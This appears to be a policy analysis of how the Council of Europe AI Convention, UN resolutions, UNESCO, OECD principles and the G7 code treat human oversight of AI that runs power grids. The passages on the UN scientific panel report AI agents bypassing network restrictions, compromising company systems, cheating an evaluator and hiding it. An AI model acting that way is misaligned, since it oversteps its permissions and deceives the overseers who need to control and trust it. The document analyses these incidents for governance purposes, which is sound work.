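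Even above the threshold, information about a grid might not reach the public, because the commentary allows exceptions to the transparency duties for public order, security and other important public interests. There are good reasons not to publish how to disrupt a grid's control system, but the same exceptions could also hide a lack of human supervision over that system.

The threshold does not apply to the general oversight duty in Article 8 or the risk management duties in Article 16, so a Party cannot avoid these duties by finding that a system's effects are insignificant. It may, however, adopt lighter measures where the risks are lower.

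### The duty to consider a moratorium or ban

Article 16(4) is the closest the Convention comes to limiting the use of AI. It obliges each Party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with respect for human rights, the functioning of democracy or the rule of law. A Party could decide, for example, that no AI system may control a national grid unless engineers can disconnect it, or go further and forbid AI to choose which districts lose power in a shortage. The second rule would limit automation if it required people to make that choice, but a ban on AI alone would still allow conventional software to make it.

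The article does not require any Party to adopt a ban or a moratorium. A Party must assess whether a ban, a moratorium or another measure is necessary only if it considers a use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and the commentary leaves both judgements to the Party. A government that sees no incompatibility in an unsupervised grid need not make that assessment. If it does see one, it can still choose stricter testing or better supervision instead of a ban.

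The commentary also discourages bans as a first response. Parties should consider a ban only if a use poses an "unacceptable risk", and may first examine whether other measures would reduce that risk. Any ban should come with a review procedure, so that they can lift it once the danger has diminished or better safeguards exist. The commentary also recommends public consultation. A temporary ban on unsupervised grid control would fit this advice well. A government could require engineers to supervise the system until testing showed that it was reliable, and then reconsider the ban. But the same advice makes the Convention a poor basis for permanently reserving posts for people, unless better technology could not remove the reason for doing so.

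Article 16(1) still requires Parties to identify and assess the risks of AI, so a government cannot properly avoid the question of a ban by never examining how its grid works. Article 4 separately requires measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with a Party's human rights obligations. A government that found a use incompatible with human rights and then did nothing would breach Article 4, at least for a grid run by or for a public authority. However, Articles 4 and 16 are in Chapters II and V, so a Party that has chosen "other appropriate measures" for private companies need not apply them to a purely private grid.

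Article 16(4) requires Parties to consider a ban, and campaigners can cite it when a government has not done so. It gives governments no new power to ban. Article 22 leaves every Party free to provide wider protection than the Convention requires, and a country can regulate its own grid without a treaty.

### How Parties would enforce the Convention

The Convention relies mainly on national authorities. Under Article 26, each Party must set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance, and must ensure that it works independently and impartially, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. An energy regulator or a data protection authority could provide this institutional oversight. According to the commentary, the body may be part of a government department if it is independent enough in practice. It oversees the treaty's obligations "as given effect by the Parties", so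 a regulator whose national law did not require human supervision would struggle to demand it from a grid company.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) assigns monitoring and implementation at Union level to the Commission, which also represents the EU among the Parties. The Commission would therefore help to monitor the EU's compliance while also having to defend it to the other Parties. National authorities, however, share the work of enforcing the AI Act.

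Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The report must describe what the Party has done to apply the Convention to public authorities and to address the risks from private companies. The treaty does not set the interval between later reports or require an account of individual accidents. A government could therefore report accurately on its AI legislation and leave out a blackout, unless the Conference chose a reporting format that covered such events.

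If two Parties disagree about what the Convention requires, Article 29 obliges them to seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. They can go to a court or an arbitrator only if both agree. If an AI failure in one country cut off electricity in a neighbouring country, the neighbour could demand talks and raise the matter at the Conference, but the Convention would not entitle it to a judgment. People who lost power could complain to their national authorities. The Convention gives them no international court, so those in Council of Europe states would have to bring any case under the European Convention on Human Rights.

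A Party can also withdraw under Article 35 by notifying the Council of Europe's Secretary General, without giving a reason. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the notice was received, so a notice received on 10 January would take effect on 1 May. A government that wanted to automate its grid could probably leave the Convention before it could install the system. Withdrawal would still be politically awkward, and it would not end the government's duties under other human rights treaties.

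### Signatures and ratifications

As of 23 October 2026, the Convention had 21 signatories: the EU, 15 Council of Europe member states, and five other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). Ten signed on the opening day, 5 September 2024. Albania became the 21st on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Only the EU had ratified the Convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

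The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. After the fifth qualifying ratification, the Convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period. Even if the four missing ratifications had all arrived on 24 October 2026, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

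The missing ratifications will almost certainly have to come from outside the EU. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed the Convention, although all of them belong to the Council of Europe. The Council of the European Union decided that "only the Union should become a party", because the treaty largely overlaps with the AI Act and the EU therefore has exclusive power to conclude it. EU law makes the Union's agreements binding on its member states, but they cannot help bring the Convention into force. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, 15 have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. At least three of the 19 must ratify the Convention for it to take effect.

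The EU has left its member states one way to join the Convention later. It wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If the other Parties refuse, the Commission is to propose that the member states join alongside the Union. But the Parties will settle their voting rules only after the Convention enters into force, so member states that join this way cannot be among the first five to ratify.

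The United States signed on the opening day, under President Biden. In October 2026 the status list still showed it as a signatory, with no ratification and no declaration about private companies. Under the customary rule recorded in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory has a duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose before ratifying, but it can end this duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. The Biden administration's signature is poor evidence that a later administration will ratify.

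States that took no part in the negotiations, such as China and India, can join only by invitation. The Committee of Ministers may invite them after the Convention enters into force, if the existing Parties consent unanimously.

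## What United Nations resolutions say about human oversight

China and India took no part in negotiating the Council of Europe's Convention, but both sponsored resolution 78/265, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. The Assembly's resolutions on AI therefore address countries that the Convention may never bind. However, they are only recommendations, and they give less detail on human oversight of civilian AI than the Convention's commentary does. Among UN texts, a 2021 recommendation by UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and a General Assembly resolution on nuclear weapons come closest to reserving decisions for people.

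### Resolution 78/265 and its oversight clause

Resolution 78/265 is mainly about economic development. The Assembly resolves in its first operative paragraph to close the gap in AI between and within countries, and much of the rest concerns funding, training and access to technology. Human oversight appears once, in paragraph 6(k), one of 17 measures the Assembly encourages.

The clause has the same wording in the draft of 11 March 2024, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), and in the adopted text, published in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the General Assembly during its seventy-eighth session* (2024). The only noticeable change was to the list of sponsors, which more than doubled in ten days. Any bargaining over human oversight must have taken place before the draft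 appeared, so there is no public series of drafts that records it, as there is for how the right to human review was removed from the Convention.

Paragraph 6(k) encourages states to promote transparency, predictability, reliability and understandability in AI systems that "make or support decisions impacting end-users". It also encourages "promoting human oversight", for example through human review of automated decisions and related processes. Other examples, where appropriate and relevant, are "human decision-making alternatives" or effective redress and accountability for people harmed by automated decisions.

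These examples suit a person whom a computer has refused a loan or a benefit. That person has received a decision, can ask someone to review it, and may be better off afterwards. An AI system that runs a power grid mostly sends instructions to equipment, such as to raise a power station's output or switch a line out of service, so customers would receive nothing to contest. It is also unclear whether households are the "end-users" in question, because they use the electricity but the grid company's staff use the AI system.

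Paragraph 6(k) fits rationing better. If an AI system chose which districts would lose power during a shortage, its decision would harm identifiable people, and the paragraph would support having an official review that decision. But it does not specify when the review should happen. A review the following week might improve the next rationing plan without helping anyone who had needed the power.

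The examples are also joined by "or", so a government could argue that a grid company had provided human oversight by compensating customers after a blackout, even if nobody had been monitoring the system. Compensation alone would not meet the EDPS's definition, which requires an operator who monitors the system and can intervene.

Even for decisions about individuals, the Assembly asks very little of states. It "encourages" them to act "where appropriate", in line with their own priorities, circumstances and national approaches to regulation. A government that did nothing about human oversight could cite any of these phrases in its defence.

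Other measures in the same list are more useful for infrastructure, although they do not mention human oversight. The Assembly encourages states to support testing AI systems for risks before deployment, ways for users and third parties to report faults and incidents, and investment in physical security and risk management. A regulator could cite these measures when requiring a grid company to test its AI on a simulated network before deploying it, but none of them requires that anyone be able to disconnect the AI once it is deployed.

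### The call to stop using some AI systems

Paragraph 5 is more forceful. In it, the Assembly "calls upon" all member states and, where applicable, others to refrain from using, or stop using, AI systems that nobody could operate without breaching international human rights law, or that pose "undue risks" to human rights, especially the rights of people in vulnerable situations.

The first test would rarely exclude an AI system that runs a power grid, because it would nearly always be possible to operate the system lawfully, if only by adding safeguards. The second test is more likely to exclude one. A government might conclude that an AI system poses an undue risk if it can cut off power to hospitals and nobody can override it. But "undue" implies weighing the risk against the benefits, and a grid company could reply that its AI had prevented more blackouts than it was likely to cause. The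 resolution does not appoint anyone to settle such a disagreement.

Paragraph 5 goes further than Article 16(4) of the Convention, which only requires Parties to consider a ban, but paragraph 5 is not legally binding.

Neither text reserves any task for people. A government could comply with paragraph 5 by withdrawing the AI, or by changing the system until the risk was acceptable, for instance by giving engineers an independent way to disconnect it. If a later version could run the grid safely with nobody in the control room, paragraph 5 would give no reason to keep the engineers.

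Human rights organisations including ARTICLE 19, Access Now and Privacy International nevertheless commended the paragraph in a joint statement, *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, and noted that getting such language accepted had been "an uphill battle". They urged states to go on to ban particular technologies, such as software that claims to recognise emotions, but proposed nothing for infrastructure. They also objected that the Assembly had handled the text only in plenary, bypassing its usual committees.

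ARTICLE 19 and the other signatories' main concern about the resolution's scope was that it covers only AI "in the non-military domain". They argue that a blanket military exemption is inconsistent with international law, and that no standard separates military from civilian uses when one system serves both. For example, an AI system that balances a national grid also helps supply the country's military bases. The natural reading is that the system remains civilian, because supplying electricity is its ordinary purpose, but the Assembly did not define the boundary. Unlike the Convention, the resolution has no separate exemption for national security. A government could therefore remove parts of its grid from the Convention's scope on security grounds, and those parts would still fall within the scope of paragraph 5.

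### Later resolutions and the Global Digital Compact

The Assembly adopted a second resolution on AI, 78/311, on 1 July 2024, again without a vote. China proposed it, and the United States and Russia were among the sponsors. It concerns capacity-building, which means helping developing countries build and use AI. It describes good AI systems as "human-centric" and requires respect for international law, but it contains no clause on human oversight or on what people should do while a system is running.

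In this resolution, "infrastructure" mostly means digital networks that poorer countries lack. The UN General Assembly encourages governments to include the deployment and use of AI in their national development plans, and calls for wider access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills. A country with frequent power cuts and few trained engineers may want an AI system to help maintain its electricity supply because the system needs fewer people. Anyone who proposed a limit on automation at the UN would have to explain why it should apply to such countries.

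Governments adopted the UN's *Global Digital Compact*, a set of principles and commitments on digital technology, on 22 September 2024. One of its principles is a responsible and human-centric approach to digital and emerging technologies throughout their life cycle, "with effective human oversight". This principle is broader than paragraph 6(k) because it does not depend on a decision about an end-user. The life cycle expressly includes operation, so the principle would naturally cover an AI system in a control room.

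The Compact's principle is broad but lacks detail. It does not define "effective" or give an example. Its wording, "our cooperation will advance", commits governments to promoting an approach together but does not make any single government responsible for ensuring that someone oversees a particular system.

Agreement on the Compact was also less complete than its adoption suggests. More than ten states objected under the "silence procedure", which treats a draft as agreed unless someone objects before a deadline, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. Russia then tried to amend the Pact for the Future, to which the Compact is annexed, as the summit to adopt it opened. The amendment concerned UN interference in states' domestic affairs, not AI. A UN rule on how a country staffs its power grid could easily provoke the same objection.

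Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up two bodies that the Compact had promised, a scientific panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. Paragraph 4(f) lists "robust human oversight of artificial intelligence systems" among the subjects for the Dialogue. The wording had changed in 17 months from "human oversight" to "effective" and then "robust" human oversight, but the Assembly was now asking governments only to discuss such oversight.

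### The scientific panel on loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Under resolution 79/325, it produces an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it may publish shorter briefs. It can therefore assess whether people can control AI systems, but it is not supposed to tell governments to require such control. Like the Dialogue, it is not allowed to cover military AI.

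The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first findings on 1 July 2026. The central warning of its *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also warns that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

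This difficulty is particularly serious for critical infrastructure, because a state's positive obligation to protect life depends largely on prior warnings. If the first clear evidence of danger from an AI-run grid is a national blackout, the obligation arises too late to prevent that blackout. The panel's reports might help show that governments knew of the general problem, but not that they knew a particular system was dangerous.

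In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticises the preliminary report's definition of AI. He compares it with earlier definitions by the OECD and the EU and finds that successive versions have obscured the people who design and develop the systems. He fears that policies based on the report will do the same. The criticism has some merit for human oversight, since a duty to oversee is useless unless it falls on someone. But the definition does not have to assign responsibility, because a separate clause can, as Article 3 of the Convention does when it distinguishes public authorities from private companies.

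The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI addressed human control directly in a brief of 21 September 2026, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief covers a series of events between May and July 2026, in which AI agents bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was training and testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks. According to the brief, no person directed the individual steps, and the agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

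The press release for *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts by itself. This is more useful for a power grid than anything in resolution 78/265, because engineers can test each of the three abilities. They can check whether the AI follows a changed instruction, whether a separate device prevents it from disconnecting a hospital, and whether they can switch it off while the grid keeps running.

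The panel found that stopping these agents was no assurance that people could reliably control AI agents now, let alone more capable ones. It is also concerned that the way companies now train agents can give them goals nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. If so, an engineer watching a screen for signs of trouble is a weak safeguard, because a system that hides its actions may look normal. Constraints that work even if the engineer notices nothing would then matter more, as would the ability to run the network without the AI.

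The incident is imperfect evidence about power grids because it involved agents whose task was to find weaknesses in computer systems, and the panel accepts that the most immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. An AI trained only to balance supply and demand would have fewer chances to learn such behaviour. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its likelihood. In keeping with its mandate, it makes no recommendations, but it reviews practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments. It also warns that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders, and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Governments that accepted this would find it harder to treat grid automation as a purely domestic matter, at least where neighbouring countries share power lines.

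### The Global Dialogue of July 2026

Governments held the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, before the panel published this brief. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In its opening statement, the European Union called the Dialogue the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

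Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN and one of the meeting's two co-chairs, called for "safety by design and meaningful human oversight", IT-Online reported. He also hoped the meeting would be AI's "San Francisco moment", an allusion to the 1945 conference that produced the UN Charter.

The outcome was more modest, as the Dialogue does not negotiate rules and its main product is a co-chairs' summary that does not commit any government. The co-chairs observed four areas of "emerging convergence". The first two in the UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* are the promise of AI for development, weighed against its risks, and the persistent divides between countries in computing power, data, skills and institutions. CADE lists human rights, child protection and international co-operation among the other recurring themes. Infrastructure was also a theme, but again as something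 countries need to develop AI. Neither account lists whether AI should run a country's existing infrastructure among the main themes.

The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, could have more consequences. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website says that the president of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs on 16 October 2026. Under paragraph 8 of resolution 79/325, the co-chairs are to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". These will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue on their present terms.

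A government that wanted international rules on AI in critical infrastructure could therefore ask for the subject to be a priority area. If it succeeded, it would have an agreed statement that the subject needs attention, which is far short of a rule but more than any of these resolutions now provides. The Dialogue's list of subjects already includes "robust human oversight", so the government would only have to apply an accepted concept to power grids.

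### The UNESCO Recommendation of 2021

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is older than all these resolutions and stricter on human oversight. UNESCO's member states adopted it at the General Conference in November 2021. The UN General Assembly took note of it in the preamble to resolution 78/265 but did not repeat its provisions on human control.

According to the Recommendation, people may choose to hand over control to an AI system in limited contexts, but the system can never replace "ultimate human responsibility and accountability". States should ensure that it is always possible to attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity. This does not stop a company from automating its grid, because the company is a legal entity and can accept responsibility for a system that no employee supervises. In the Recommendation, human oversight also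 includes public oversight, so UNESCO's use of the term covers some of what regulators do.

Two other sentences come closer to limiting automation. One states that life and death decisions should not, as a rule, be ceded to AI systems. The other calls for "final human determination" when a decision may involve life and death or its effects are irreversible or difficult to reverse. Both would let an AI advise but require a person to decide.

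On a power grid, this wording would plausibly apply to rationing, since cutting off a district can kill someone who depends on a ventilator at home. It might also apply to shutting down part of the network in a cold winter. It would be much harder to apply to the thousands of small adjustments that keep supply and demand in balance. Any one of them could in theory contribute to a fatal blackout, but nobody would ordinarily call it a life and death decision, and a person could not make them all in time.

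The phrase "as a rule" in UNESCO's Recommendation allows exceptions. The Recommendation is not binding, but UNESCO's constitution requires member states to submit its recommendations to their competent national authorities within about a year, which means governments must consider the text. The United States was not a member in 2021 and took no part in adopting the Recommendation.

### Human control in resolutions on weapons

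The General Assembly deals with military AI in separate resolutions, which start from particular functions, such as the use of force, rather than from AI systems in general.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, in December 2023. Resolution 78/241 passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against it. A second resolution, 79/62, passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions and with Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed. The United States supported both but voted against a further resolution on the subject in 2025.

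The first two resolutions concern weapons, but neither requires a person to control one. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, including on "the role of humans in the use of force", and in 2024 it arranged consultations in New York. The Assembly was trying to advance talks on a possible treaty. States in those talks disagree about how much human control to require.

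The Assembly went further on nuclear weapons in late 2025, when it adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and order a launch. The Assembly asked states with nuclear weapons to keep these systems under human control and oversight, and to declare this as their policy. This is close to a limit on automation, because it reserves the decision to use a nuclear weapon for people, however reliable the machine is. More than 110 states voted in favour and over 40 abstained. The United States and Russia, which have by far the largest arsenals, were among the few that voted against.

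Despite their opposition, these countries may still support human control over nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that they would keep people in control of the actions critical to using nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. Governments can hold a principle as their own policy and still object to the General Assembly setting the terms. Similarly, a country that would never leave its power grid control rooms unstaffed might vote against a resolution calling for them to be staffed.

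The nuclear resolution shows how the Assembly could word a text on infrastructure. It could name a function, such as choosing which districts lose electricity or restarting a network after a blackout, and call on states to keep it under human control. Resolutions 78/265, 78/311 and 79/325 contain no such provision.

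## The OECD AI Principles and the G7 Code of Conduct

The UN General Assembly mainly addresses governments, while the OECD and the G7 also address companies, which would usually decide how many engineers to keep in a control room. In its AI Principles, the OECD asks both developers and operators to provide for human oversight, and it calls for ways to override a system that misbehaves. The G7's code of conduct never mentions human oversight, although it lists interference with critical infrastructure among the risks that developers should examine. Neither text is legally binding.

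### From "human determination" to "human agency and oversight"

The OECD's governing Council adopted the Principles in May 2019, updated their definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the rest in May 2024. The text contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations to governments. Human oversight appears in Principle 1.2, on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.

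Giardini and Fritz (2024) found in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* that the OECD had replaced "human determination" in this principle with "human agency and oversight". Under the current text, "AI actors" should implement mechanisms and safeguards, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", that suit the context and the state of the art. In 2024 the OECD added that these safeguards should also address misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose.

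"Determination" suggests that a person makes the decision, while "oversight" allows a machine to make it under supervision. In 2021, UNESCO called for "final human determination" of life and death decisions. The OECD's change from "determination" to "oversight" therefore made its wording better suited to requiring supervision than to limiting automation. Little was lost in practice, because human determination had only been an example of a safeguard, as human oversight is now. A company can choose a different safeguard and still follow the principle. It can also provide a "capacity" for oversight without using it, for instance by giving engineers the power to intervene without assigning anyone to monitor the system.

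The principle applies to AI actors, which the OECD defines as those who play an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, including organisations that deploy or operate AI. It therefore covers both a grid company that buys an AI system and the developer that sells it.

The phrase "state of the art" could strengthen or weaken the principle over time. If developers invent better tools for supervising AI, operators should adopt them. But if AI systems become too fast for anyone to follow, an operator could argue that the state of the art no longer includes human review of each action.

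### The clause on overriding AI systems

The 2024 revision also added Principle 1.4(b), under which mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate, to ensure that AI systems "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" if they risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour. Because a risk of harm is enough, an engineer could override a system before it caused a blackout. Undesired behaviour is also enough, even if it is harmless. The clause does not specify who should provide the mechanisms, but Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for respecting all the principles according to their roles, so a grid company could not leave the matter entirely to its supplier.

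"Safely" may be the hardest requirement in the clause to meet, because engineers, conventional software or a second AI system must be able to run the grid once the first AI system stops running it.

The clause does not require a person to do the overriding. In the background information printed before the Recommendation, the OECD summarises the change as ensuring that systems can be overridden, repaired or decommissioned safely "by human interaction", but that phrase is not in the clause that governments adopted. Nor is it in the OECD's press release on the revision, as Knowledgespeak reprinted it.

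A grid company might install a second AI system that monitors the first and disconnects it if it behaves strangely. If no employee can disconnect either system, this arrangement still satisfies the clause as adopted, but not the summary. A person who could disconnect them would be a different kind of check, which matters most if the two systems share a weakness, for example because the same developer trained both on similar data.

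The advantage of the adopted wording is that it clearly permits automatic cut-outs that act faster than people. But adding "by human interaction" would not necessarily rule these out, because a company could install an automatic cut-out and also give an engineer the means to disconnect the system.

The summary has less authority than the clause. The OECD warns on the cover page that opinions in the additional material do not necessarily reflect the official views of its member countries. It does not explain why the summary and the clause differ. Perhaps it seemed obvious when the summary was written that a person would intervene, or governments may have wanted to leave room for automatic safeguards. A government could argue that the clause means intervention by a person, because the Principles are complementary and should be considered as a whole, and Principle 1.2 mentions human oversight.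 But Principle 1.2 mentions it only as an example.

No court is likely to settle this point, because the Recommendation is not law. The point would matter more if a legislature copied Principle 1.4(b) into a statute, since it would probably copy the clause and not the summary. A legislature that wanted a person to have the final say would have to add that requirement. Even then, the statute would guarantee that someone could intervene but would not require anyone to monitor the system and notice when intervention was necessary.

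### The governments behind the Principles and the next review

By May 2024, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the Principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. They include all OECD members, so the United States has endorsed a text on human oversight even though it has not ratified the Council of Europe's Convention. China, India and Russia are not OECD members, but they belong to the G20, whose leaders in June 2019 welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. The G20 drew on the original version, which did not yet contain the clause on overriding AI systems.

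The OECD article argues that each government can adapt non-binding principles to its own circumstances and pace. It adds that the Principles address tangible risks, such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations, and that the OECD deals with hypothetical scenarios in other ways. An AI system that resisted human control might have counted as hypothetical in 2024, but the distinction between tangible and hypothetical risks is harder to maintain after the events of mid-2026 that the UN's scientific panel described.

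The Recommendation's second half gives little support to an automation limit. The OECD advises governments to help trustworthy AI systems move from research to deployment, and to adopt "outcome-based approaches" that leave flexibility in how to achieve a goal. An outcome-based rule might set a maximum number of hours without electricity and let the company decide whether to meet it with people or machines. A rule that reserves control-room posts for people would remove that choice. The OECD also expects AI to displace some workers. It recommends training, social protection and access to new jobs for them, but does not suggest that governments keep them in their old jobs.

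The next review of the Recommendation should come by May 2029, because the OECD's Digital Policy Committee must report on it to the Council no later than five years after its revision, and at least every ten years after that. The committee's first such report led to the 2024 revision, including Principle 1.4(b). A government that wanted "by human interaction" in the adopted text could propose it during the next review or earlier, since the Council changed the definition of an AI system in 2023 without waiting for a review.

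### The OECD's 2026 guidance for companies

The OECD has since explained in more detail how companies should apply the Principles. Two of its committees approved the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 26 January 2026, and the OECD published it on 19 February (Petterson, *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*). All OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU back it, according to the OECD. Due diligence here means a continuing process in which a company looks for harm it might cause or contribute to, acts to prevent it, checks the results and helps repair any damage.

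The OECD (2026) divides companies into three groups: suppliers of data, money and equipment; companies that design, develop, deploy or operate AI systems; and companies that use AI in their own business. A grid company that buys an AI system would normally be in the third group, although one that adapts an existing model for its network could be in the second. The OECD's guidance lists potentially high-risk uses of AI, drawn from other frameworks, including "uses in critical infrastructures that may pose risks to health and safety".

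Most of the advice on human control is for the second group. The OECD suggests that these companies review how people are expected to use and oversee the system's output when they assess serious risks. It also suggests mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. Before deployment, companies could draw up a response plan that defines how far decisions are automated or left to human operators. For a grid, such a plan might let the AI reroute power but leave the restart after a blackout to engineers.

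A company that only uses AI receives less detailed advice. It should find out where it uses AI, ask its suppliers about their safeguards and, where feasible, test the systems it builds into its products and services. Some examples apply to all three groups, including contingency plans for failures and procedures for phasing out AI systems safely. None of these examples specifically involves the user keeping a qualified person in charge, although the user would employ that person.

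The guidance is more useful on what should happen after a failure. If severe harm is occurring, the OECD considers it important to stop deploying the system "in a responsible manner" until the company can manage the risk. Once a model has proved capable of causing harm, the OECD wants a high bar for returning it to service and extensive testing first, ideally with outsiders involved. For activities that are hard to stop, such as government services, it recommends a roadmap for stopping them gradually. A grid company that relied completely on its AI might need such a roadmap, but a gradual exit would help little if the system had begun to cut off power to hospitals.

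The OECD ranks risks by likelihood and severity, and judges severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how far it can be repaired. A company that faces an unlikely but very severe risk and a likely but milder one should show that it is monitoring both. This approach suits power grids, since an operator could not dismiss the risk of a national blackout just because its AI had an excellent daily record.

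The OECD says that companies should treat AI as a way to enhance human capability, not to replace human labour, and that by consulting workers they can guide it towards applications that "supplement human work rather than automate it away". Here the OECD seems to object to automation itself, and a trade union could quote the passage to a grid company that planned to remove all staff from its control room. But the passage concerns how companies should develop and use AI in general, and it does not require that any task be done by people. In the same document, the OECD praises the automation of dangerous jobs and the use of AI in smart grids to predict when equipment will need maintenance.

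The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD warns that its examples are not a checklist and will not suit every situation. It is meant for multinational companies. Many grid operators work in only one country, but their AI suppliers may well be multinationals, and the OECD expects suppliers to consider how their customers will use a system. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, from OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that had lobbied for a stronger text, expresses disappointment that the guidance does not identify the many human and environmental risks of AI. The OECD chose not to concentrate on particular risks so that the guidance would not go out of date, but this leaves each grid company to decide whether the loss of skilled engineers is a risk worth examining.

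People who believe a company has ignored the OECD's standards can complain to a National Contact Point, an office that each participating government maintains to promote those standards and help resolve complaints. The OECD expects the new guidance to help these offices consider alleged violations.

### What the G7 Code asks of developers

G7 leaders agreed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023. It contains eleven actions and builds on the OECD Principles, which at the time still referred to human determination. The Code does not use the word "oversight" and contains no provision for a person to be able to approve, override or stop what a system does. It describes good AI as "human-centric" but does not define the term.

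Action 1 is the most relevant to infrastructure. Developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, using both internal and independent external tests. When they design these tests, they commit to pay attention to a list of dangers, as appropriate. Under health and safety, the list includes "the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure". It also includes a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city". A blackout can spread this way when one power line fails and overloads other lines.

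The G7 therefore identified the danger but did not choose human oversight as a response. The wording best fits a general-purpose model that somebody might misuse to attack a grid. A developer could test whether the model can break into control software and train it to refuse such requests. But an AI system sold to run a grid is meant to control physical equipment. Its developer should still test whether the system is safe, but could follow Action 1 completely and deliver a system that nobody supervises.

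Several other actions would help human supervisors where a system has them. Under Action 2, organisations should monitor for faults, incidents and misuse after deployment. Under Action 3, they should publish a system's limitations and its "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", clearly enough for deployers and users to interpret its output. A developer could use this information to warn against running a power grid without engineers. Action 4 encourages developers to share information about incidents with one another and with public authorities. Under Action 5, organisations should adopt risk management policies and train their staff in them, which is a form of institutional oversight within the company.

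The Code also states, in something close to a prohibition, that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". This might cover an unsupervised system that could black out a country, but the developer judges whether the risk is substantial. If tests showed that the system was safe, this passage would be no reason to keep people in the control room.

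### The consequences of addressing developers

A developer can build an override into its product but cannot ensure that someone qualified is in the control room to use it. The grid company can ensure this because it runs the control room, but the Code does not generally address companies that only buy advanced AI, though it would cover a grid operator that developed its own advanced model. Public bodies may endorse the Code, which asks organisations to apply its actions to deployment and use "when and as applicable". The Code is also limited to "the most advanced AI systems", so it might not apply to a specialised program trained only to balance supply and demand.

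This gap does not fully explain why the Code omits human oversight, because a code for developers can include it. Canada, a G7 member, has a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, and the OECD lists "Human Oversight and Monitoring" among that code's headings. The G7 could have asked developers to design systems that people can understand and interrupt, and to tell customers how many trained staff each system requires.

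Developers could still impose oversight through their contracts. A supplier might license its AI to a grid company only on condition that two qualified engineers are always on duty. Unlike the Code, such a clause could be legally enforceable between the two companies. But the Code doesn't require suppliers to insist on one, and a supplier that did would risk losing the sale to a less demanding competitor.

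In December 2023 the G7 also issued guiding principles for all AI actors, as recorded in *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society organisation that campaigns for binding rules on AI. But under the G7's reporting scheme, companies answer questions about the code for developers.

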